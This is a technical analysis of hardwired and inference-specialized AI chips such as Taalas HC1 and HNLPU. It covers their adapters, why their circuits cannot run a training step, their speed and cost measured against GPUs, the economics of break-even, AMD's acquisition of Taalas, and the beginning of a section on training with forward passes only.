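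Adapters are the most direct way for an HC1's owner to change the model's behavior. For a layer with weights W and input x, a LoRA adapter adds a correction calculated from two much smaller grids, A and B, so the output becomes Wx + B(Ax). The neuron in the table above has a fixed first weight of 2. An adapter that adds 0.5x₁ would raise its output from 9 to 10.5, as if that weight were 2.5.

The adapter has too few weights to correct every weight in the grid independently. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical adapter of rank 16 (A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns) has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the grid's 16.8 million. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that adapters with 0.22% as many weights as a 7-billion-weight model raised its score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 32.5 to 40.8.

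HC1 may have other adjustable parts. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* (2026), an analysis published after AMD bought Taalas, says the ROM may store positions in lookup tables instead of the weights themselves. If position 3 in a table held the value 0.5, every weight stored as "3" would equal 0.5. The owner could load a new table that changed this value to 0.6, but that would change every weight stored as "3". The analysis also describes switches that set the connections between the chip's circuits at startup. It cites no source for either feature, and Taalas's announcement mentions neither.

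HNLPU has no adapters yet, but its embedding tables are rewritable. For gpt-oss 120B, the input table has about 580 million numbers, almost fourteen times as many as the 42-million-weight adapter described earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. By rewriting it, an owner could change how the model represents each token, though not the layers that follow. A supplier could prevent this by putting the tables in ROM too.

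### Why the circuits cannot complete a training step

In mask ROM and metal embedding, a weight is stored as a via or the path of a wire, and no signal inside the chip can change either one. Laboratories can cut or add a few wires on a finished chip with a focused ion beam, a tool for repairing prototypes, but they could not do this for billions of weights, let alone at every training step.

The chip also can't calculate the transposed product, Wᵀe, but for a different reason. Suppose x₁ in the HNLPU example also goes to a second neuron, where its weight is −1. If the error signals at the two neurons are 0.1 and 0.3, backpropagation has to calculate 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1 for x₁. The chip has wires from x₁ to the region for its weight in each neuron, but logic gates pass signals in only one direction, and the chip has no adder to combine the errors for x₁. Within the first neuron, the "2"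 region has already added x₁ and x₃ together, so the circuits after it can't tell the two apart.

A second array wired for Wᵀ would solve this, but inference would not use it. The shared multipliers in Taalas's patent application would have the same limitation if the chip adds up the selected products along fixed lines, though Taalas has not published enough to confirm that HC1 does this.

A conventional ROM that sends its weights to separate arithmetic units is a weaker barrier to training, because the units could in principle multiply each weight by an error signal instead of an input and add up the results in a different order. The owner could not do this if the control circuits allow only the forward pass, but a modest change to the design might make it possible. A supplier would therefore have to check the arithmetic and control circuits as well as the ROM.

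The owner could also do the backward pass on another processor. Meta and OpenAI have published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 120B, so anyone can download them and calculate Wᵀe elsewhere. The hardwired chip still would not be useful for ordinary training, because its forward pass would use the old weights after the first update. The chip could help to train adapters, since the original weights stay fixed, but the other processor would have to do most of the computation unless the owner used a training method that needs only forward passes.

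## Measured performance against GPUs

Whether a hardwired or inference-specialized chip beats a GPU depends on whether the comparison uses per-user speed (the tokens per second one user receives) or throughput (the tokens per second the chip produces for all users together). Energy and cost per token depend mostly on throughput, because a chip's power draw and hourly price change much less than its output. Batching, or processing several users' requests together, raises a GPU's throughput, but each added user slightly slows the others' responses.

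Suppose a GPU takes 10 milliseconds to fetch a model's weights and another 0.1 milliseconds to compute each user's next token. It costs $3.60 per hour and always draws 1,000 watts. A second chip with the same price and power draw generates 2,000 tokens per second but can serve only one user at a time.

| | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
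|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, 1 user | 99 | 99 | $10.10 | 10.1 joules |
| GPU, 100 users | 50 | 5,000 | $0.20 | 0.2 joules |
| GPU, 400 users | 20 | 8,000 | $0.125 | 0.125 joules |
| Second chip, 1 user | 2,000 | 2,000 | $0.50 | 0.5 joules |

The second chip is 20 times as fast as a GPU, but a busy GPU produces tokens at a quarter of the cost, so both makers could truthfully advertise an advantage. The cost column uses the formula in Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, which divides the hourly price of a GPU by the tokens it produces in an hour at a chosen speed per user.

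Real GPUs show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describe a GPU configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Users got tokens about ten times as fast, but each token cost about thirty times as much. Some AI companies now sell "fast modes" at higher prices. A company can create such a mode without secret hardware by putting fewer users on each GPU, according to jianyuh's *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026).

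### GPU benchmarks

MLPerf Inference is the best-known industry benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research groups, sets the models, questions and response times, and chip makers run the tests themselves under those rules. This makes the results more reliable than advertising but less independent than outside testing.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, was one of the models in the April 2026 round, where it answered questions in mathematics, science and programming. The offline test has no time limit and lets a system answer the questions in any order. The server test limits the response time, and the interactive test limits it more tightly. NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens per second in the offline test, 1.56 million in the server test and 251,000 in the interactive test. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*,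 the offline result came from 288 GPUs in four GB300 NVL72 racks. That is about 8,700 tokens per second per GPU. The tighter time limits explain at least part of the tenfold drop from the offline test to the interactive test, but NVIDIA took its figures from several submissions, and some may have used smaller systems.

In the September round, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 NVL72, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Better software alone had raised results by up to 1.6 times since April, so a comparison between a GPU and a specialized chip can be out of date within months. In the training version of MLPerf, NVIDIA used 8,192 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks to train DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's quality level in about two minutes. Reaching that level takes far less work than a full training run, but the result shows that this family of GPU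 racks is strong at both inference and training.

MLPerf provides little evidence about specialized chips. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that the April round covered accelerators from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Google did not enter its current TPU, and AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test.

SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark, InferenceX, and updates it continuously. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes tests across hundreds of chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* put NVIDIA's B200 first for gpt-oss 120B, the OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues chose for their hardwired design, with 44,489 tokens per second per GPU. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and each user received 50 tokens per second. The 44,489 figure appears to include prompt tokens. If so, each GPU generated about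 4,900 tokens per second and served about 100 users at once.

Chip makers can draw opposite conclusions from InferenceX data. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* objects to a cost comparison that NVIDIA presented in March 2026, which used 4-bit weights and multi-token prediction, where the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. AMD compared 8-bit results without multi-token prediction and found that its MI355X made tokens more cheaply than NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 at 60 or more tokens per second per user. Which company's settings are realistic for a buyer depends on whether the buyer accepts 4-bit weights.

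The speed at which users receive tokens matters just as much when comparing GPU generations. According to SemiWiki's summary of the February InferenceX results, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell racks reached up to 100 times the throughput of an H100 at high speeds. They produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar, depending on the speed. Part of the gain comes from the number format, because the best Blackwell results used 4-bit numbers and the H100 baseline used 8-bit ones.

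### How fast a GPU can serve one user

Specialized chips have their largest advantage over GPUs when a company wants the fastest possible answer for one user. An eight-GPU B200 server can read 64 terabytes per second from its HBM. To run GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, the server must read about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token in 4-bit form. If memory speed were the only limit, it could generate about 3,000 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis found that ordinary serving software reached only 256 on the best GPU system.

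Much of the lost time goes into starting, stopping and synchronizing kernels, the thousands of small programs that ordinary software runs on the GPU for every token. Memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, adds to this and has not improved between GPU generations. These delays take up most of the time when the GPU serves one user, but matter little when they are spread across hundreds.

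A program called TileRT avoids many of the delays by compiling the whole of decode into a single program that keeps running on the GPU. It plans most of the work in advance, as Groq's compiler does, so that the GPU can fetch data, calculate and communicate at the same time. It can also give GPUs different jobs. For a closely related version of GLM-5, one GPU chooses which earlier tokens to look at, and the other seven carry out the attention calculation. SemiAnalysis measured these speeds for one user:

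| Software and number format | 1,000-token prompt | 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TileRT, 8-bit, on eight B200s | 494 tokens/s | 340 tokens/s |
| Best ordinary software, 4-bit | 256 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s |
| Best ordinary software, 8-bit | 136 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s |

TileRT's speed reduced its throughput, since each server could handle only one request at a time. With the longer prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting prompts and answers. A GB300 NVL72 rack processed about 240 tokens per second per GPU while serving twelve users at 154 tokens per second each. TileRT also supports only a few models, and a change in the attention mechanism can force its developers to redo much of the plan.

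Even perfect software would not make a GPU as fast as the fastest SRAM chips. If a model uses all of its 70 billion weights for each token, a server has to read 70 gigabytes per token in 8-bit form. An eight-GPU server that reads memory at 64 terabytes per second could do this at most 914 times per second, which limits each response to 914 tokens per second. Multi-token prediction can raise this limit somewhat, but SemiAnalysis concludes that Cerebras still serves such a model faster than any eight-GPU server could.

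### Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova

The best outside measurements of these companies' services come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services as a customer would. It can measure speed and price, but each provider chooses how many chips to use, how many users share them and which number format to run, so the measurements can't show how much the hardware contributes.

For gpt-oss 120B in its highest reasoning mode, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists Cerebras at 1,851 tokens per second, SambaNova at 710 and Groq at 478, followed by Google's Vertex service at 423 and Databricks at 328. Only Cerebras has a large lead. In the lowest reasoning mode, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Fireworks, which runs models on GPUs, at 615 tokens per second and Groq at 473. The host Eigen AI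 reached 681, narrowly beating SambaNova. The Groq results come from its own cloud service and probably describe its older chips, so they are a poor guide to the Groq 3 LPU that NVIDIA now sells.

The differences shrink further when comparing the time to finish a whole task, which also includes reading the prompt. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 0.9 minutes for Cerebras, 3.0 for SambaNova and 3.7 for Groq. Microsoft's Azure, a general cloud service, takes 3.8 minutes, almost the same as Groq. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, has the lowest cost per task, at about 7 cents, and none of the three specialized companies is among the five cheapest. Prices are only weak evidence of what a chip costs to run, because they also reflect profits and discounts.

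None of these tests shows total throughput on the specialized chips. The weights of gpt-oss 120B take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they need at least two of Cerebras's wafers, which heise online says draw 15 kilowatts each. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt and, by the estimate above, generates 4,900 tokens per second for about 100 users. To match its energy per token, the two wafers would have to produce 147,000 tokens per second, enough to serve about 80 users at 1,851 tokens per second each. Cerebras might be able to do this, but its speed for one user does not show that it can. The target would be somewhat lower if the comparison included the power used by the rest of the GPU server.

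### HC1's speed

Taalas advertises that HC1 generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user, running Llama 3.1 8B with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the precise figure as 16,960. AI Central puts the card's power draw at about 200 watts, while The Kaitchup puts it at about 250. Taalas compared HC1 with other hardware by combining results from several sources.

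| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user, Llama 3.1 8B | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| NVIDIA B200 | 594 | Taalas |
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | NVIDIA |

Outsiders who tried Taalas's public chatbot saw speeds close to the claimed one. Heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports about 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions and nearly 20,000 for "what is 2+2?". When asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot instead wrote a 14-chapter outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) leaves out a video because the answer appeared so quickly that the video would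 have looked like a screenshot. CNX Software relied on the speed the chatbot displayed, so its test was not fully independent. But a near-instant answer is hard to fake, and the claim is probably about right.

HC1's advantage largely disappears when a GPU serves many users. *99.5k tps on a B200*, by the developer sdan, reports a total of 99,500 tokens per second for the same model on one B200. That is almost six times HC1's output if HC1 serves one user at a time, and Taalas has not published a figure for several users. At 200 to 250 watts, HC1 generates 68 to 85 tokens per joule. The B200 generated about 100 tokens per joule if it drew 1,000 watts. The B200 total may include prompt tokens, and sdan gives no speed per user, so the two chips might differ more than these figures suggest. For a single user, HC1 is far more efficient, since a B200 at 594 tokens per second and full power would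 generate only 0.6 tokens per joule. Taalas's claim to need a tenth of the power of GPU inference therefore cannot be true for every way of using a GPU.

A country that received HC1s would benefit most from them in applications where each user needs an immediate answer, such as voice assistants. The GPU might do as well per unit of energy on less urgent work, such as translating millions of documents overnight. Long documents would be a problem for HC1. SemiAnalysis is preparing a test based on real programming work by AI agents, with a median prompt of 140,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 18 gigabytes of KV cache for such a prompt at 16 bits per number. Even at 4 bits, the cache would be 4.6 gigabytes, far more than HC1's on-chip SRAM could plausibly hold.

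Taalas has also simulated a group of its chips running the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. According to The Kaitchup, the group would generate about 12,000 tokens per second for one user, compared with 494 in SemiAnalysis's fastest GPU result for a model of similar size. But nobody has built the group, and links between chips add delays that HC1 avoids because it is a single chip.

### HC1's output quality

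Speed comparisons are fair only if each chip runs an equally good version of the model, which is doubtful for HC1 because it uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A contractor who worked on quantization and evaluation for Taalas writes in The Kaitchup that the low precision "clearly impacts model quality". This is fairly strong evidence that the loss is real, since the contractor had access to the work and otherwise praises the chip. The size of the loss is unclear because Taalas has not published a score that can be compared with the original model's.

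Differences between services suggest that a published score for the original model cannot replace a test of the chip itself. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss 120B on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each of several services. The median score was 93.3% on Cerebras, 86.7% on Groq and 80% on Azure, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. All the services offered the same model, so settings and software must have caused much of the difference. The owner of a hardwired chip could correct faulty software, but could only partly correct, through adapters, for weights that the maker had rounded too coarsely.

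The model HC1 runs is also old, and it was small even when it was new. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and heise online notes that a quantized version runs, very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. HC1's speed can partly compensate, because a program can run the model many times on the same question and keep the best answer. This works well if the program can check answers with little computation, as with some mathematics problems, and much less well if the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

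### What companies are buying

Since late 2025, large companies have spent heavily on chips specialized for inference. In December 2025, NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired much of its design team. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that the deal cost $20 billion and was NVIDIA's largest. In March 2026, NVIDIA presented the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of Groq 3 LPUs that is now in production.

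Cerebras has won large customers too. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the company, reportedly for more than $10 billion. OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast programming model. By February, it was serving the model at more than 1,200 tokens per second, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison quotes. In July, AMD announced that it would integrate Cerebras chips into its systems, according to IT Masters Mag's *AMD adquiere Taalas para reforzar sus chips de inferencia AI*. These deals show that customers will pay for faster answers, but not that they want chips that cannot train, since Cerebras's wafers can also train models.

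The large cloud companies' own inference chips are also flexible. Microsoft presents its Maia 200 as an inference accelerator, but heise online describes it as a general-purpose design for many AI models, with 216 gigabytes of HBM. At 16 bytes per weight, one chip could hold the standard training state of a model with 13.5 billion weights. Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025 as a chip for the "age of inference", but its engineers discuss it as one of the company's training supercomputers. In both cases, "inference chip" describes the main intended use and is little indication of whether the chip could train a model.

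Buyers have a good commercial reason to prefer flexible chips. A company with a pool of GPUs can move them between prefill, bulk text generation and fast answers within hours, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates that changing the mix of specialized machines takes months. A company that misjudges demand for fast answers either leaves some of its fast machines idle or turns away customers who would have paid extra. Xiaomi and Z.ai created fast services by running TileRT on GPUs instead of buying specialized chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2026 that she still expects GPUs to make up most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models.

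Taalas is the clearest exception, since HC1's main weights cannot change. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026 and completed the purchase in November, for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports, citing AMD's quarterly filing, that up to $1.4 billion of that depends on certain conditions. The price suggests AMD sees commercial value in the technology, but AMD may not sell hardwired chips on their own. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, which can train models (AMD, 2026). A supplier that wanted to share only the hardwired part might have to order a separate product.

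## What a hardwired chip costs and when it pays

A GPU owner can load a new model in minutes at almost no cost, but switching models on hardwired hardware requires buying another chip. Someone also has to pay for the plates that print the new weights before the factory can make the first of the new chips. A hardwired chip therefore saves money only if people use the same model heavily for a long time.

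### Photomasks and one-off costs

A factory prints a chip layer by layer, using light and photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A modern chip needs about 70 masks. The factory can reuse a mask on thousands of wafers, so masks add little to the cost of each chip in a large order but a lot in a small one. Masks, design work and testing are the main parts of the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), which the maker pays once per design, however many chips it sells.

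Masks cost more for newer manufacturing processes. Li estimates $2 million to $3 million for the older 28-nanometer process. Liu and colleagues estimate about $30 million for a full set in a 5-nanometer process, which prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light. That light can't pass through an ordinary transparent mask, so the factory needs reflective masks, which cost five to eight times as much.

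An ordinary chip spreads this cost well because every copy uses the same masks. A large hardwired model needs several chips, each with different weights.

### HNLPU's cost estimate

If every weight had its own multiplier, gpt-oss 120B would fill more than 200 different chips, and the masks alone would cost over $6 billion at $30 million per set. HNLPU's metal embedding fits the model on 16 chips, which cuts the cost of the masks to $480 million.

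The 16 chips also share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the reflective ones. The published totals imply that the shared masks cost about $27.7 million and each chip's other ten cost about $2.3 million, or $36.9 million for all 16 chips. Masks therefore cost $64.6 million in total. Wafers, testing, packaging, licensed circuit designs, design software and services add $119.4 million, which brings the total to $184 million.

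A re-spin, a new manufacturing run with different weights, costs less because the maker reuses the shared masks. The total is $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million is for new versions of the other masks and $7.4 million is for wafers, testing and packaging. Liu and colleagues made similar estimates of the initial NRE for other models.

| Model | Weights | Estimated NRE | NRE per billion weights |
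|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million | $4.8 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million | $2.2 million |
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 billion | $184 million | $1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million | $0.5 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million | $0.5 million |

The largest model has 125 times as many weights as the smallest but costs only 12 times as much. The $38 million estimate for the smallest looks low, though. A single set of masks would cost $30 million, leaving $8 million for everything else, compared with $119 million for gpt-oss 120B.

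In January 2026, Liu and colleagues revised their estimate of the NRE for gpt-oss 120B down to between $59 million and $124 million. The low end of that range is less than the masks alone cost in the first version, so they must have changed their assumptions about mask prices too. The estimate is still rough, given how much it changed in five months.

### Testing the comparison with GPUs

The first version of the paper claims that HNLPU delivers 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's H100. It compares eight HNLPU systems (128 chips in total) to a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three years.

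| | Eight HNLPU systems | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $184 million | $300 million |
| Servers and networking | $2 million | $150 million |
| Data center | $0.04 million | $35 million |
| Electricity | $0.19 million | $45 million |
| Total | $186 million | $530 million |
| Tokens per second | 2.0 million | 450,000 |

In this comparison, HNLPU costs about a third as much and generates 4.44 times as many tokens, so it produces 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar. Two re-spins, one for each yearly update, raise its cost to $275 million and lower that advantage to 8.57 times.

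The cluster's 450,000 tokens per second come from a measurement of 45 tokens per second on an H100. Liu and colleagues write that they tuned each system for its best throughput, but 45 is far too low for a GPU that serves many users at once. It is low even for one user, since SemiAnalysis measured 205 tokens per second per user on H100s running the same model.

If everything else stays the same, HNLPU's cost advantage disappears once an H100 generates 45 × 12.65 = 569 tokens per second. With yearly re-spins, the threshold is 386. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* reports 8,973 tokens per second per GPU for prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. That figure includes prompt tokens. Only about a ninth of the total, or about 1,000 tokens per second, are newly generated, which is still above both thresholds.

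SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* uses prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' test with texts of about 2,000 tokens. It gives costs instead of speeds, but the speeds can be calculated from those costs and the price of $1.17 per GPU-hour. In the table, a cost advantage below 1 means the H100 is cheaper.

| Test on H100s | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Generated tokens/s per H100 | HNLPU's cost advantage | With yearly re-spins |
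|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not given | 45 | 12.65 | 8.57 |
| SemiAnalysis, 1,000-token prompts | 78 | About 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| SemiAnalysis, 1,000-token prompts | 117 | About 1,300 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| SemiAnalysis, 8,000-token prompts | 50 | About 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| SemiAnalysis, 8,000-token prompts | 113 | About 590 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| SemiAnalysis, 8,000-token prompts | 205 | About 270 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

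At the speeds most chatbots need, then, the first version would cost more per token than the H100. In the test closest to Liu and colleagues' own, at SemiAnalysis' lower speed of 78 tokens per second per user, HNLPU would cost three to four times as much.

HNLPU does better when users want fast answers or send long texts. It would give each of 216 users about 1,160 tokens per second, without the loss of throughput that fast service causes on GPUs. Wizwand's *Text Generation Throughput on 64K Serving Scenario (Single H100 GPU)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 200 to 300 tokens per second for an H100 on gpt-oss 120B, below both thresholds. But HNLPU would slow down on long texts too, because the KV caches of 216 long texts would not fit in its 5.1 gigabytes of on-chip buffers.

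The table also favors HNLPU because it leaves out the prompt tokens that the GPUs process, and GPUs read prompts much faster than they write answers. HNLPU sends prompt tokens through the same pipeline as generated ones, so a long prompt leaves less capacity for generating answers. If both kinds of token count, even the H100s in the fastest test processed 2,428 tokens per second, more than four times the higher threshold.

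The result also depends on Liu and colleagues valuing HNLPU at what it would cost to make but the GPUs at their selling price, which includes NVIDIA's profit. They write in one passage that they assume a single HNLPU system, but the cost table clearly uses eight. A single system would have to recover the same NRE from an eighth of the tokens, which would reduce the advantage from 12.65 to about 1.6 even against an H100 at 45 tokens per second.

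The revised paper raises the claimed cost advantage with yearly updates to between 41.7 and 80.4 times. It still claims 5,555 times the throughput of an H100, so its H100 baseline is still 45 tokens per second. An H100 would now need to generate roughly 1,900 to 3,600 tokens per second to match HNLPU on cost. In SemiAnalysis's tests, H100s reach the lower end of that range only with short prompts and 78 tokens per second per user. If the revised costs are right, HNLPU would be somewhat cheaper than H100s for most uses, but by far less than 40 times.

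But a buyer today would compare HNLPU with newer GPUs. At 117 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens, including prompts, at $0.124 for the H100 and $0.027 for NVIDIA's GB200. On longer prompts, SemiAnalysis' ranking shows the B200 processing about five times as many tokens per second as the H100. The GB200's cost may be somewhat understated, because SemiAnalysis counts only some of the chips in some configurations. Even so, a single new GPU generation could cancel most or all of the advantage reported in the revised paper.

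The claimed energy advantage shrinks in the same way. Liu and colleagues calculate that HNLPU would generate 36 tokens per joule, more than 1,000 times the H100's 0.035. Signal65's *AI On Premiseses A Look at OpenAI OSS 120B* (2025) reports 3.95 generated tokens per joule for the H200 when it summarizes text. Against that figure, HNLPU would still be about nine times as efficient, which is useful where power is scarce. It would save little money, since electricity makes up less than a tenth of the H100 cluster's cost.

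### The break-even rule

A hardwired chip pays for itself if the model serves enough tokens before it becomes outdated:

tokens served > NRE ÷ saving per token

The saving is the cost per token on the best alternative hardware minus the cost per token of making and running the hardwired chips. With an NRE of $38 million and a saving of $0.05 per million tokens, the chips have to serve 760 trillion tokens to break even. If 50 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, this would take just over four years. Running nonstop at full speed, about 1,400 of Taalas's HC1s could produce that many tokens in a year.

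A hardwired chip can save at most what the alternative costs, and a busy GPU runs a small model very cheaply. The B200 running Llama 3.1 8B generated 99,500 tokens per second. At $1.86 per hour, SemiAnalysis's price for the similar GB200, a million tokens would cost about half a cent. Even if the hardwired chips cost nothing to make and run, they would have to serve 7,300 trillion tokens to recover $38 million. For bulk work with a model this small, a hardwired chip probably can't compete.

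The economics of a hardwired chip are much better for fast service to one user at a time. Serving a single user at 594 tokens per second on a B200 costs about $0.87 per million tokens at the same hourly price. If a hardwired chip saved that entire cost, it would break even after about 44 trillion tokens, which 82 HC1s could generate in a year. Customers would have to want that speed all day, though, because an operator can fill the GPU with other users' requests when demand is low.

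Most of HNLPU's cost comes with the first set of eight systems. If the $7.4 million for wafers, testing and packaging in a re-spin covers all eight, a second set with the same weights would cost less than $10 million. Over three years at full capacity, that is about $0.05 per million tokens, compared with $0.98 for the first set. H100s generate tokens for about $0.16 per million in SemiAnalysis's cheapest short-prompt result, so the second set would save about $0.11 per million. At that rate, HNLPU would break even with H100s after about 1,600 trillion tokens, or nearly nine sets running at full capacity for three years. The GB200 generates tokens for about $0.054 per million, which leaves almost no saving to pay back the NRE.

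A government that shared these chips to withhold training would not need to break even. By the first version's costs, eight HNLPU systems would cost $186 million over three years. About 1,000 H100s, at 2,000 tokens per second each, could do the same work for $53 million. The government would pay an extra $133 million to supply hardware that can't train a new model, though the extra cost per token would be lower if several countries used the same hardwired model. A large state could afford that, but it would also have to pay for a re-spin every time the recipients wanted a better model.

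### Small chips in large numbers

Li's design, ITA, would use the cheaper 28-nanometer masks and spread the NRE over many laptops and other consumer products instead of a few powerful systems. Li estimates the cost per device at three production volumes.

| Devices made | NRE per device | Model with 1.1 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $250 | $314 | $415 |
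| 100,000 | $25 | $89 | $190 |
| 1 million | $2.50 | $66 | $167 |

The NRE makes up most of the cost per device at 10,000 devices but very little of it at a million. A supplier could therefore lower the cost per device by giving many recipients the same model.

The manufacturing costs in the table are less convincing. Li prices the 520-square-millimeter chip for the smaller model at $52, but each of the eight 460-square-millimeter chips for the larger model at only $14. Smaller chips have fewer defects, but that can't explain so large a difference. At the same price per square millimeter, the larger device would cost about $420 before any NRE. Both estimates also assume a very dense layout that Li's own area calculations don't support. With more realistic wiring, Li expects the larger model to need 18 chips and cost $350 to $400.

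### How long a model stays useful

Taalas deals with outdated models by replacing them quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas has to change only two of a chip's more than 100 layers and puts its tape-out time at about two months. Tape-out is when a design goes to the factory, so manufacturing, testing and delivery may add to the wait. Taalas could shorten it by keeping unfinished wafers in stock, as Liu and colleagues suggest for HNLPU, and printing only the last layers for each new model.

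In the company's launch announcement, Bajic put total spending on HC1 at $30 million and claimed that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware. Another model should cost far less than the first. Liu and colleagues' ten changeable masks cover four layers of wiring and cost about $2.3 million per chip design. If masks for two layers cost half as much, Taalas would pay roughly $1.2 million to change two layers for a new model. At a saving of half a cent per million tokens, it could recover this after 240 trillion tokens, or a year's output from about 450 HC1s. The low cost of new masks helps more with small models than with large ones, since a model that fills 16 chips needs 16 new sets.

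The evidence on how quickly users replace models is thin. Li assumes that suitable models change every one to two years, but notes that Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after only three months. Liu and colleagues assume that a model stays in production for about three years, with GPT-4 as their example, and receives new weights each year. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, just over two years after releasing it in March 2023, and had replaced it as the main model well before then.

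A model can remain useful after a newer one is released. OpenAI published gpt-oss 120B in August 2025, and SemiAnalysis was still tracking the cost of running it with prices from July 2026. Taalas presented HC1 about 19 months after Meta released the model built into it. People who use AI for difficult programming or research may switch within weeks, because they value better answers more than cheaper tokens. A company that uses AI to sort customer emails may have no reason to switch for years.

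Li suggests hardwired chips for cars, robots and other embedded systems, and for stable models in fields such as medical diagnosis and legal document analysis. The best candidates are probably tasks where the model is already good enough and testing a new version is expensive. Li rules out research models that change every month, models that keep learning, and models that adapt to each user, although a chip with rewritable adapters could handle some models of the last kind. Li compares a suitable model to the long-term support versions of Linux, which companies choose because they change slowly.

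A hardwired chip can also become outdated even if its model does not, because GPUs keep getting cheaper to run. Suppose a hardwired chip costs $0.01 per million tokens and a GPU costs $0.06, a saving of $0.05. If the next GPU lowers the cost as much as the GB200 did compared with the H100, it generates a million tokens for about $0.013, and the saving falls to $0.003. A forecast that assumed the original saving would last three years would greatly overstate the total savings.

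An agreement to limit AI development might make hardwired chips a better investment. If states trained fewer large models, each model would stay competitive for longer and serve more tokens before it needed replacing. But GPU makers could still lower their costs unless the agreement also covered new hardware.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD announced on August 6, 2026, that it was buying Taalas, and it has since completed the purchase. Hardwired chips had depended on a startup, and now a company with an established server business is behind them.

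AMD wants to pair the chips with its Instinct GPUs, connect them to its Helios racks and Epyc processors, and let customers program them through its ROCm software, according to SiliconANGLE. Taalas's team joins AMD's AI group under Vamsi Boppana, who says the deal will give customers more choice. A model the size of gpt-oss 120B would need at least six HC2s, Taalas's next chip.

A customer who combined hardwired chips with GPUs would lose only part of the system's value if the hardwired model fell out of use early. The customer could run a stable, heavily used model on the hardwired chips and newer models on the GPUs. A country that received hardwired chips without GPUs would have no fallback and would depend on its supplier for every new model.

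## Learning without backpropagation on inference hardware

A hardwired chip cannot calculate the error signals that backpropagation needs, and the maker of a programmable chip can leave the backward pass out of its software. A model can still learn through zeroth-order optimization, which uses the value of the loss but not its gradient. The computer changes the weights slightly, runs forward passes, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss.

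### How forward passes can replace the gradient

The method starts with a random list z that has one number for each weight. The computer adds a small multiple of z to the weights w and measures the loss, then subtracts the same multiple from w and measures the loss again. The two losses give an estimate of the gradient:

g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / (2ε) × z

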